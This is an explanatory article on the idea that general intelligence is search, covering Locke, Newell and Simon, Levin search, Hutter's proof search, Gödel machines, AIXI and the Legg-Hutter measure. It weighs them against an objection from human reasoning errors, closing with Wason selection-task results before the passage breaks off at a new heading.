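# Human reasoning errors and the theory of general intelligence as search

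## What does it mean to treat general intelligence as a search?

Several theories in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy describe general intelligence as a form of search. A search is a procedure that generates candidates step by step and stops when one of them passes a test for meeting the goal. The candidates may be routes, proofs, plans or computer programs. On this view, a chess player looking for a move and a mathematician looking for a proof are using the same kind of procedure on different candidates.

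People are the usual example of a general intelligence, and they make mistakes when they reason. They drop steps, misremember premises and accept conclusions that do not follow. The logic they trust could conceivably be wrong itself. One objection to theories that treat general intelligence as search starts from these points. Its strength depends on what "search", "general" and "error" mean, and on which of the several theories it targets.

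### The parts of a search

A small proof is enough to show how a search works. Suppose that 12 divides a whole number n, and the task is to show that 2 divides n, using only these rules:

- Rule A: if 12 divides n, then 3 divides n.
- Rule B: if 12 divides n, then 4 divides n.
- Rule C: if 4 divides n, then 2 divides n.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the search can be in | The list of statements about n established so far; at the start, only "12 divides n" |
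| Operators | The permitted moves from one state to another | Adding the conclusion of a rule whose condition is already on the list |
| Generator | The part that proposes the next candidate or step | Going through the rules in the order A, B, C and taking the first that adds something new |
| Tester | The part that judges whether a candidate is a solution | Looking for "2 divides n" on the list |
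| Stopping rule | The condition under which the search ends | Ending when the tester finds the goal, or when no rule adds anything new |

The generator first applies rule A, which adds "3 divides n" to the list. The tester does not find the goal, so the search continues. Rule A has nothing more to add, so the generator applies rule B, which adds "4 divides n". The goal is still missing. Rule C then adds "2 divides n", which the tester recognizes as the goal, and the search stops after three steps.

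The step through rule A was wasted, since the proof needs only B and C. A heuristic, which is a rule that directs a search to promising candidates without guaranteeing success, would have avoided that step. A common heuristic is to work backwards from the goal. Here the goal is "2 divides n", and only rule C ends in it. Rule C requires "4 divides n", which only rule B provides, and the condition of rule B is the given fact.

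With three rules the saving is trivial, because the list can take only six forms. In a larger problem, where every state offers b possible moves and the solution is d moves away, a blind search may have to try up to b<sup>d</sup> sequences. With ten possible moves at each state, there are a million sequences of six moves and a trillion of twelve. Most of the theory of search is about ways to find a solution while examining only a small fraction of the sequences.

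Separating the generator from the tester also answers a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for something unknown if they wouldn't recognise it when they found it. The searcher needs only a test for the answer. For example, someone trying to prove that 2 divides n knows, before finding the proof, that it must end with that statement.

### From Locke to heuristic search

The idea is older than computers. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke distinguished what people see at once, such as that a circle is not a triangle, from what they have to work out, such as that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles. People can't compare the three angles directly with the two right angles, so they have to find other angles that equal both. Locke called it "reasoning" when the mind uses intermediate ideas like these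 to discover the agreement it is searching for.

Later in the *Essay*, Locke divided reason into sagacity, which finds the intermediate ideas, and illation, which orders them and perceives the connection at each step. This resembles the division between generator and tester, although Locke described sagacity only as quickness in finding ideas and offered no procedure for it.

Locke also attributed errors in reasoning to failures of memory and to haste. Each step in a demonstration must be immediately certain, and the reasoner has to remember every step. Memory fails in long deductions, so, he wrote, "men embrace often falsehood for demonstrations". He compared a long proof to a face reflected from mirror to mirror, growing a little dimmer each time. In his chapter on reason, he observed that people who are eager to know more, or who favour an opinion they already hold, often draw the inference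 before they have seen the connection.

Alan Turing brought the idea to computing in a 1948 report on intelligent machinery, where he suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He compared this to evolution, which he regarded as a search for combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built a research programme in psychology on the idea that intelligence is a search. With their colleague J. C. Shaw they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. In *Human Problem Solving*, their account of the theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell estimated that a brute-force search for the same proofs would have had to examine so many possibilities that the count would be hundreds or thousands of digits long. For its harder proofs, the program typically searched trees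 of about fifty branches. They attributed this to selectivity, since the program made essentially no use of the computer's speed at arithmetic. They argued that people depend on selectivity too, because human thinkers handle one process at a time, keep about seven symbols in short-term memory and need five or ten seconds to store a new one permanently.

The central notion in Simon and Newell's theory is the problem space, a person's internal representation of a task. It consists of possible situations and ways of getting from one to another. An experimenter can describe the task from outside, but the person solving it works within this representation. The psychologist John R. Anderson (1993) called the problem-solving state probably the most basic term in the conception. Simon and Newell used "search" to mean a process definite enough to write as a program and run, and they warned readers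 against imagining a little person inside the head who does the searching.

By 1976 Newell and Simon had extended the idea to every system that solves problems by manipulating symbols, whether human or machine. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that such a system generates symbol structures and progressively modifies them until one is a solution. They presented it as a generalisation from two decades of programs and experiments, not as a proven result. They also denied that the amount of search measures intelligence. Chess programs of the time might examine a million branches, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred because their knowledge kept them from considering most bad moves.

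Checkmate is easy to recognise, but a chess player in the middle of a game has no direct test for a winning move. Human players and programs both use approximate measures of how promising a position looks. Newell and Simon acknowledged that these measures are often wrong, but they still counted this kind of play as search.

A recent definition puts the idea in compact form. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, quote Locke's passage and define reasoning as the search for a connection between the concepts in a question and the concepts in an answer, through a chain of intermediate concepts. They write the process as

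s<sub>1</sub> = f<sub>1</sub>(x), s<sub>2</sub> = f<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>), …, s<sub>k</sub> = f<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>k−1</sub>)

where x is the problem, s<sub>t</sub> is the state after step t, and f<sub>t</sub> is the operation applied at that step. A test H(x, s<sub>t</sub>) takes the value 1 when it indicates that the goal has been reached, and the process halts at the first k for which H(x, s<sub>k</sub>) = 1.

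A process is a search in this sense only if both the choice of the next step and the moment of halting depend on the intermediate states. A routine that applies the same three operations in the same order to every input is therefore not a search. In the divisibility proof, rule C becomes available only once "4 divides n" is on the list, and the process halts only once "2 divides n" is there. The value of k was 3 with the rules in their fixed order, but it falls to 2 for a generator that skips rule A.

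Nwadike and colleagues wanted the definition so they could tell whether a language model had reasoned its way to a correct answer or recalled it from its training data. The formula does not require the steps to be correct. They treat correctness separately and call it validity. A written chain of reasoning is valid when each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A chain can therefore have the form of a search and still be invalid.

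### What "general" adds

A general intelligence can handle many different kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program with narrow ability, by contrast, may beat every human player but be unable to do anything else. Researchers roughly agree on this description of general intelligence but disagree about what else it involves.

Many definitions use people as the measure. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean the same scope of intelligence that we see in human action. Rosa and Feyereisl of GoodAI, in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), call a machine human-level if it can solve as many tasks as most humans, at least as accurately. They concede that the term is vague and has no universal definition.

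In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to measuring intelligence by human standards. They argue that such standards shift, as when people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. Such standards also favour whatever humans happen to do well. Humans learn language easily but find logical reasoning about abstract propositions hard, and a standard based on another creature would weight those abilities differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest instead that general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. This ability comes in degrees along many dimensions, and they see no principled way to reduce it to a single score. They also doubt that the phrase "general intelligence" refers to any unified capacity.

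How many errors a general intelligence may make depends on the definition. If the standard is human accuracy, a machine can qualify while making as many mistakes as most people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition requires no particular success rate.

### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that general intelligence is search may be making a claim about people, about an ideal, or about machines.

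The descriptive claim, that people reason by searching, is a hypothesis in psychology, so the evidence for it has to come from human behaviour. Simon and Newell recognised that the Logic Theorist showed that a few simple processes suffice for finding proofs, but not that people use the same processes. They noted some resemblances between the program and people. For instance, the program's success on a problem depended on which problems it had been given earlier, much as a human subject's does. They also admitted important differences. Some critics reject the descriptive claim altogether and hold that much human reasoning is not search.

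Treating general intelligence as a search can mean claiming that perfect intelligence would be optimal search. The best-known formal versions of this claim are Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs through all possible programs, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal agent. Neither is a theory of human psychology, and a person could at most approximate such an ideal, perhaps badly.

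The constructive claim is that a machine built as a search could be generally intelligent, which could be true even if no human had ever solved a problem by searching. Rosa and Feyereisl work from this claim and regard intelligence as a tool that searches for solutions in complex and uncertain environments. They define a skill as any assumption about a problem that narrows the search or points it somewhere more promising. In their example, a newborn child who has to get to an airport would practically never arrive by trying actions at random, because there are too many possible actions and situations. A child who has learned to crawl, then walk, then open doors has far less left to search. Skills in this sense are heuristics, and Rosa and Feyereisl do not expect them to be perfect.

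### Ways of being right and wrong

A rule or procedure is sound if it never yields a false conclusion from true premises. Rule B is sound because every number divisible by 12 is also divisible by 4. The reverse rule, which infers "12 divides n" from "4 divides n", is unsound because 4 divides 8 but 12 does not. Reversing a conditional this way is a familiar human mistake.

A set of statements or a formal system is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. A formal system is a language with axioms and mechanical rules in which a program can check every proof. A reasoner can be consistent and still make unsound inferences. Someone who reverses rule B to conclude from "4 divides n" that 12 divides n has not contradicted herself, since both statements are true when n is 24, but her conclusion does not follow from what she knew. Sound rules applied to true premises, however, never produce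 a contradiction, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true.

A search is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and reliable if its accepted answers are right with a stated high probability, such as 99 per cent. An engineer's rule of thumb that fails once in a thousand uses is unsound but, by that standard, reliable. Giving up does not count against a search's reliability, because the search has failed to solve its problem but has not accepted a wrong answer.

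Errors also differ in whether they repeat. A random error, such as miscopying a digit, happens by chance and is unlikely to recur when someone repeats the step independently. If two people check a proof and each independently overlooks one faulty step in ten, both will overlook the same faulty step only one time in a hundred. A systematic error has a lasting cause, so repeating the step reproduces it. If both checkers believe that conditionals can be reversed, the second will miss that mistake too, and so would a hundred more checkers with the same belief. Locke's examples include both kinds. A lapse of memory in a long proof is largely due to chance, but fondness for an opinion one already holds biases reasoning in the same direction every time.

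### The argument from human error

With these terms in place, the objection can be set out in steps.

1. The theory of general intelligence as search takes human reasoning as an instance of intelligent search.
2. A search counts as intelligent only if it is reliable.
3. Human reasoning is often wrong.
4. Therefore the theory fails.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that human reasoning is reliable. Premise 3 is meant to contradict that, so "often" has to mean often enough to make reasoning unreliable. An error rate of one in a million would be consistent with the other premises. The argument also requires a fixed standard of reliability and range of problems, because a person may be nearly infallible at counting change but poor at judging probabilities.

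The descriptive claim is that human reasoning counts as search, so it includes premise 1 but not premise 2. Simon and Newell said that a theory of problem solving should predict how a problem solver performs and how changes in the solver or the task alter the behaviour, but they did not require the performance to be good. Anyone who uses the argument against the descriptive claim therefore has to supply premise 2 from another source.

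The ideal claim, by contrast, requires a higher quality of search than premise 2 does, because an optimal search must do as well as any search could. It does not need premise 1, so its defenders can leave people out of the argument entirely, unless they also want to say that human thinking comes close to the ideal.

Supporters of the constructive claim need some version of premise 2 for their machine, with a standard of reliability that suits its tasks. They don't need premise 1 if their only evidence is what the machine can do. But Newell and Simon counted the success of search models of human thinking as part of the case that symbol-manipulating machines could be intelligent, and anyone who argues this way needs premise 1, because the argument relies on people being an instance.

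None of the three claims includes premise 3, which has to be tested by experiment. Premise 2 is more a question of what the word "intelligent" should mean, and not everyone accepts it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that even a system with outstanding general intelligence can be expected to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious, and that such failures do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. They are writing about AI systems, but their definition of general intelligence also covers people and other animals.

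In a more radical version of Premise 3, human logic itself is faulty, however carefully people apply it. Everyone would then make the same systematic errors, and the people looking for those errors would be reasoning by the same faulty rules.

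## Where do the formal theories assume correct reasoning?

The claim that perfect intelligence would be optimal search has several mathematical versions, and each of their theorems depends on some component working without error. Human reasoning errors can undermine such a theory only if they affect that component.

### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin's method, published in 1973, applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. One such problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 91. Anyone can check the answer, 7 and 13, with one multiplication. In general, a problem consists of a function g and a target x, and a solution is any y for which g(y) = x.

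Levin's method runs every possible program and checks whatever the programs print. Each program p has a prior weight of 2<sup>−l(p)</sup>, where l(p) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, writes the procedure as a short loop:

1. Set a time budget T to one step.
2. Run each program p for at most T × 2<sup>−l(p)</sup> steps, including the steps it takes to check the output.
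3. Stop if an output passes the test. Otherwise double T and return to step 2.

With a suitable coding of programs, the weights add up to no more than 1, so a round with budget T takes at most about T steps. If some program p solves the problem, the search succeeds after roughly

time(p) ÷ 2<sup>−l(p)</sup> = 2<sup>l(p)</sup> × time(p)

steps, where time(p) includes the check. This is the program's own time divided by its prior weight. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, and so for the best one, although nobody has to know which program that is.

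Suppose the best program is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps. Its weight is about one in a million, so the search takes about a billion steps. In the loop, the program first gets enough time when T reaches 2<sup>30</sup>, which gives it 1,024 steps. That round takes up to 1.07 billion steps, and the earlier rounds together take about as many.

The slowdown depends on the length of the program, not on the difficulty of the instance. If the same program needs a million steps for a larger number, the search needs about a trillion, still about a million times as many. For realistic programs, Schmidhuber puts the factor typically far above 10<sup>1000</sup>.

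Almost all the programs in this search print nonsense or run forever. This slows the search but does not make the result wrong, because the tester rejects the nonsense. Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the search has to verify every output, since a program can output anything. The theorem therefore assumes a correct tester but nothing about the quality of the generator.

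A faulty tester can make the search return a wrong answer. For example, a tester that multiplies the two numbers but compares only the last digit of the product with the last digit of 91 would accept 3 and 7, because 21 also ends in 1. The search stops at the first output that passes, so it would return this wrong answer every time it ran. A tester that rejects correct answers makes the search slower or endless, but doesn't make it accept wrong ones. Even a tester that rarely errs is a concern, because the search may run it on millions of candidates.

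Levin's method also needs the tester to be fast, which rules out many problems. Hutter's example is multiplying two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. As far as he knew, checking the result with certainty takes about as long as computing it by a fast method. The difficulty is greater for learning from rewards over a lifetime, because directly testing one way of behaving could take the whole lifetime.

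### Hutter's search through proofs

Marcus Hutter's algorithm handles problems of this kind by checking programs instead of answers. The user supplies either a formal specification of the right output or a program p\* that is known to give the right output but may be slow. The algorithm then looks for a proof that another program gives that output within a stated time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching the space of all proofs in a formal system instead of the space of all programs. A computer can do this because it can list the proofs one after another.

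Three processes run side by side on an input x:

- Process A, with 10 per cent of the computing time, goes through the proofs. It looks for any that end in the statement that a program p gives the same output as p\* on every input and never takes longer than a time bound t<sub>p</sub>. It puts each such program on a list.
- Process B, also with 10 per cent, calculates the time bounds of the listed programs for the input x and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
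- Process C, with the remaining 80 per cent, runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on. When a program finishes, C prints its output and everything stops.

Hutter proves that for every program p with a proof of this kind, the total time is at most

5 · t<sub>p</sub>(x) + d<sub>p</sub> · time<sub>t<sub>p</sub></sub>(x) + c<sub>p</sub>

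where time<sub>t<sub>p</sub></sub>(x) is the time it takes to calculate the bound t<sub>p</sub>(x). The constants d<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>p</sub> depend on p but not on x. For large inputs the first term usually dominates, so the algorithm is only about five times slower than the proved bound of the fastest program that has one.

The standard method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations, and a faster one takes time proportional to n<sup>2.81</sup>. Nobody knew whether a method existed that needed only about n² log n. If one exists and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already runs within about five times that method's time bound on large matrices, even though nobody has discovered it.

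The price is in the constants, which Hutter estimates as

d<sub>p</sub> = 40 · 2<sup>l(p) + l(t<sub>p</sub>)</sup> and c<sub>p</sub> = 40 · 2<sup>l(proof) + 1</sup> · O(l(proof)²)

Here l(proof) is the length of the proof in bits, and the last factor grows no faster than the square of that length. A proof of 100 bits, about twelve typed characters, makes c<sub>p</sub> about 10<sup>32</sup> times that last factor. Useful proofs are much longer. Hutter calls the bounds tremendous and says they seem to spoil a direct implementation.

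Process C prints its output without checking it against p\*, because checking could take as long as running p\*. Only the proof guarantees that the output is right. The algorithm therefore assumes that the formal system is sound, at least for statements about what programs compute and how long they take. It also assumes that the proof checker is correct. This second assumption is modest because checking a proof is mechanical and takes time at most proportional to the square of the proof's length.

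Hutter credits the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out that no proof inside the formal system can establish that the algorithm always gives the same output as p\*. Such a proof would also establish that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Hutter's proof that the algorithm is correct is made outside the system, so anyone who uses the algorithm needs some other reason to trust the axioms.

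### What one contradiction does to a proof search

In classical logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Logicians call this explosion. Let A be any statement that a formal system both proves and refutes, and let B be any other statement at all. The derivation takes four lines:

1. A. (The system proves it.)
2. A or B. (If A holds, then "A or B" holds, whatever B is.)
3. Not A. (The system proves this too.)
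4. B. (One of the two holds by line 2, and line 3 excludes A.)

Now let B be the statement that a program which prints 0 and stops takes at most two steps and gives the same output as p\* on every input. Process A in Hutter's algorithm will find a proof of this statement and put the program on its list. It will do the same for every other program, with every time bound. Process C then runs whichever program has the lowest bound, and either prints that program's output, even if it is wrong, or runs forever because the program never stops.

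Process A must work through all the shorter proofs before it reaches the false ones, so the algorithm still answers correctly on inputs that it finishes before then. This delay is the same for every input, so the algorithm reaches the false proofs on all sufficiently hard inputs. Testing it on easy inputs would not reveal the problem.

In Hutter's setting, a single false axiom often does as much harm as a contradiction, because it leads to one. Suppose the axioms state that program q always agrees with p\*, but the two differ on the input 7. A formal system that can reason about programs can also follow a finite computation step by step, so it can prove that q and p\* give different outputs on 7. This contradicts the axiom, and the system can then prove any statement.

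Levin's search cannot fail this way because it checks each finished answer against the problem. If one of its programs contained an inconsistent theorem prover and printed absurd answers, the tester would reject them. Hutter's method instead checks the argument for trusting a program and then accepts what the program prints.

Explosion holds in classical logic but not in every logic. Paraconsistent logics reject one of the steps in its derivation, so that a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) includes such a logic among the foundations of its theory.

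### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithm never changes its own search procedure, so it can never get rid of its enormous constants. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that can change its search procedure. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher running in parallel. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's software and looks for a proof that making a rewrite now would bring higher utility than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Utility is usually the machine's expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

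Schmidhuber proves that a rewrite of this kind is globally optimal. The machine must prove that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search, and the utility of continuing includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. If waiting for a better rewrite were worthwhile, the machine could not prove this. The theorem covers any utility function that a formal language can express, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent.

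A program that builds a proof can add an axiom, apply an inference rule or record an observation of the machine's memory. The instructions reject any invalid inference, so a false conclusion has to come from a false axiom or a bad observation. The axioms cover a great deal:

| Axioms about | Schmidhuber's example | How they could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A counter goes up by one after each ordinary instruction | A faulty chip skips a count |
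| Reward | A certain input signal raises the total reward by 3 | The signal has another meaning |
| Environment | Inputs follow one of a stated set of probability distributions | The real distribution is not in the set |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory are 010 at the start | Someone copied the software wrongly |

There are also axioms for arithmetic and probability, and a formula for the utility. That formula can be mathematically correct and still fail to express what the designers wanted.

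Consistent axioms prevent explosion, but they don't ensure that the rewrites are good. Schmidhuber describes an agent at eight in the evening with an empty fridge and half an hour until the shops close. It can prove that it should change its plans and leave at once, since otherwise it will go hungry. If its axioms gave the wrong closing time and the shops actually shut at eight, the axioms would still be consistent and the proof valid, but the agent would arrive to find the shops closed. The optimality is relative to the axioms, so a guarantee about the real world requires true axioms.

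The locked door can also make the machine's theorems inconsistent. The machine can turn the contents of its memory, including its inputs, into new theorems. If its axioms implied with certainty that the shops would be open, observing that they are shut contradicts those axioms, and by explosion the machine can then prove that any rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber notes that probabilities avoid some of these problems. For example, an axiom that gives the shops a 99 per cent chance of being open is compatible with finding them shut.

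He makes a similar allowance for the machine's own errors. Since all physical hardware is error-prone, he suggests that the most realistic version of the machine may be one in which no theorem is certain and every statement has only some probability of being true. The hardware then doesn't have to be perfect, but the axioms must correctly describe the rate and pattern of its errors.

A mistaken rewrite can also be permanent, because it may remove the code that would have found the mistake. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm could recover from some bad changes, because at intervals it checked past rewards and undid any changes to itself that had not been followed by faster gains. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, since the older method could keep changes that were far from optimal.

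Because a Gödel machine requires proof, it has to ignore useful rewrites that it cannot prove useful, even when all its axioms are true. It may lack the time to find a proof, or the axioms may be too weak. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this because he thinks people could not do much without a proof either. His reply is questionable, because people often adopt methods that work without being able to prove that they work.

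### AIXI and universal intelligence

Hutter's AIXI makes no use of logical axioms about the world. It is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in an unknown environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action a<sub>k</sub> and receives an observation o<sub>k</sub> and a reward r<sub>k</sub>, until its life ends at cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing actions in one line:

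a<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that would produce the observations and rewards in question if the agent took the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>. These programs are hypotheses about the environment. Each has a weight that depends on its length ℓ(q), as in Levin's search, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The bracket contains the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima search through every possible future to the end of the agent's life, averaging over what the agent might perceive next and picking the best action at each point.

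Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The other is 12 bits long and predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. Going left has an expected reward of 0.8 and going right 0.6, so AIXI goes left. Planning further ahead does not change the choice, because either action would reveal which program is correct.

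If the 12-bit program describes the real environment, the agent gets nothing. It then drops the 10-bit program, which no longer fits the history, and goes right from then on. The agent acted on a false belief but followed the optimal rule throughout. AIXI therefore does not assume that the agent's beliefs are correct.

AIXI does not assume a sound logic either. Hutter says that deductive reasoning and logic are not part of its architecture. He regards all inference about the world as tentative, and logic as an idealised limit for cases where the probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1. He thinks AIXI might learn to reason logically where that brings reward, but presents this as still to be shown.

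AIXI assumes that the agent evaluates the formula exactly, remembers its whole history perfectly and lives in an environment that some program could simulate. No computer can meet the first condition, because it would have to know which programs fit the history, and some programs run forever with no sign that they will produce nothing more. At best, a computer can make a series of provisional choices that eventually settle on the right action, but it has no general way of knowing when they have settled.

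AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, is computable, though far too slow to use. It considers only programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate their own future reward, and then follows the one with the highest estimate. It therefore also depends on a sound formal system. If the axioms contained a contradiction, anything could be proved from them, so even programs that overestimate their reward would have the required proof, and the agent would follow whichever program had the highest estimate.

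Approximations can work without proofs of this kind. Hutter describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and the arcade game Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. These are small environments, but the results show that an agent can behave usefully without evaluating the formula exactly.

AIXI is also the top of a scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of any agent π as

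Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. An agent scores highly by doing well in many environments, with most of the weight on the simple ones. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does nothing useful in any environment except chess.

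Errors lower an agent's score only to the extent that they reduce its reward, and the measure sets no minimum accuracy for counting as intelligent. It therefore does not assume premise 2 of the argument from human error, that a search counts as intelligent only if it is reliable.

Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success on a single occasion. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will have noticed the pattern, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

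The score is incomputable because no program can work out the complexity K in every case. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all possible strings of bits and print the first one with a complexity above a million. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a million, which is a contradiction.

The measure also depends on the choice of reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs, because the length of the shortest program for something varies between machines. Legg and Hutter argue that this choice hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity, and they expect that length to be small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight halves with each extra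 bit of complexity, so a change of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

*Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) explains why this is more serious for an agent than for a passive predictor. When the task is only to predict a fixed sequence of bits, changing the reference machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant, because new data keep correcting the predictor. But an agent's actions affect what data it gets. For example, a reference machine might give an extremely short code to an environment in which leaving the room ends all reward forever. An agent that starts from this machine's weights, and gets some reward for staying, will never leave, so it will never make the observation that would refute its belief.

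Bennett cites a 2015 paper in which Jan Leike and Hutter argue that AIXI is the most intelligent agent if it uses the same reference machine as the measure of intelligence, but that its optimality is otherwise in doubt. Bennett quotes their statement that this "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI". The concession carries some weight because Hutter proposed AIXI. The problem resembles a systematic error more than a random one, since the agent calculates perfectly from a bad starting point and its caution keeps it from correcting the mistake.

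Bennett's alternative treats the agent as part of the world and has it prefer the rules that apply to the widest range of tasks, however long those rules are. He proves that this preference is optimal within his formalism. It is computable if a finite set of programs is enough to describe the tasks, but someone still has to decide which programs belong in that set.

### People are not among the premises

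None of the four theories assumes that people reason correctly. The bounds on Levin's and Hutter's searches concern programs, testers and proofs. The Gödel machine theorem concerns a machine with certain axioms, and AIXI is a formula. An experiment in which most people failed a logic puzzle would not change any of these results.

Hutter makes this separation deliberately. He thinks that modelling human intelligence will probably be messy, but that ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence and can be completely formalised. No theorem establishes the claim about essence. Someone who thinks intelligence consists largely in coping with limited time and memory could accept all the mathematics and still deny that AIXI captures its essence.

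The theories also leave open how close people come to the ideal. Legg and Hutter expect humans to do well in extremely simple environments. They say human performance in other environments is hard to know without experiments, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. Schmidhuber says nobody knows whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines. He adds that the formal system people start from seems to differ substantially from standard logic and probability theory.

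People can still make mistakes when they apply one of the theories. A programmer might write the tester that compares only the last digit, or a designer might enter the wrong closing time in the axioms. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to the machine they had built.

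## How often do people reason wrongly, and by what standard?

The argument from human error depends on its third premise, that human reasoning is often wrong, although the theorems about ideal search do not. Psychologists have tested versions of that premise since the 1960s, mostly with short problems that have a definite answer in logic or probability theory. On some of these problems, most people give the wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether breaking a rule of logic makes someone irrational, and about how well laboratory puzzles represent reasoning elsewhere.

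### Wason's four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the most famous of these problems, the selection task. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, K, 3 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if one of these four cards has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must pick exactly the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

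Wason wanted to know whether people without training in logic understand that testing a rule means looking for cases that would break it. His result so surprised psychologists that they published more than 300 further experiments on the task over the next fifty years.

The correct cards are D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if it has anything but a 3 behind it, and the 7 card breaks it if it has a D behind it. The K card cannot break the rule, and neither can the 3 card, because the rule allows any letter behind a 3. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3.

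In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined the results of 228 experiments. They sorted the rules into abstract rules like Wason's, everyday rules (such as one about destinations and means of transport), and deontic rules (about what people may or must do). In the percentages below, the letters and numbers from Wason's version also stand for the matching cards in the other versions.

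| Kind of rule | Experiments | D | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyday | 44 | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Deontic | 80 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

These figures overstate how well participants did, because they leave out everyone who made a selection other than the four in the table. Many of the older reports gave numbers only for those four. Stahl and colleagues (2008) published all the selections from an experiment with 351 people. Only 20 people, or 6 per cent, chose the two correct cards, but they make up 9 per cent of those who made one of the four selections in the table. Johnson-Laird and Wason had reported 4 per cent in 1970.

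Some people may read "if" as "if and only if", so that a 3 also requires a D. The usual answers would still be wrong, because any of the four cards could then break the rule and the right choice would be to turn them all. Only 19 of the 351 people turned all four.

People do much better when the rule is social. In a well-known version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and each card has a person's drink on one side and age on the other. The cards show beer, cola, 22 and 16. Most people correctly turn over the beer and the 16. Familiarity helps with some rules of this kind, such as one about the postage on letters, but Ragni and colleagues note that not all such rules depend on familiarity.

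The beer version differs from Wason's original in more than its subject matter. Its participants accept that the drinking rule is in force and look for someone who might have broken it, whereas Wason's participants have to decide whether the rule is true. Success on the beer version therefore shows that people can look for violations when told to, but not that they know a general rule for testing conditionals and merely fail to apply it to letters and numbers.

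A longer version of the meta-analysis followed in 2018. Its abstract, which Khemlani (2018) reproduces in *50 years of the selection task*, also describes experiments in which people chose cards repeatedly and learned the result each time. They first made the common error of choosing cards that fit the rule, but later corrected it by switching to cards that could break the rule.

### Syllogisms, beliefs and probabilities

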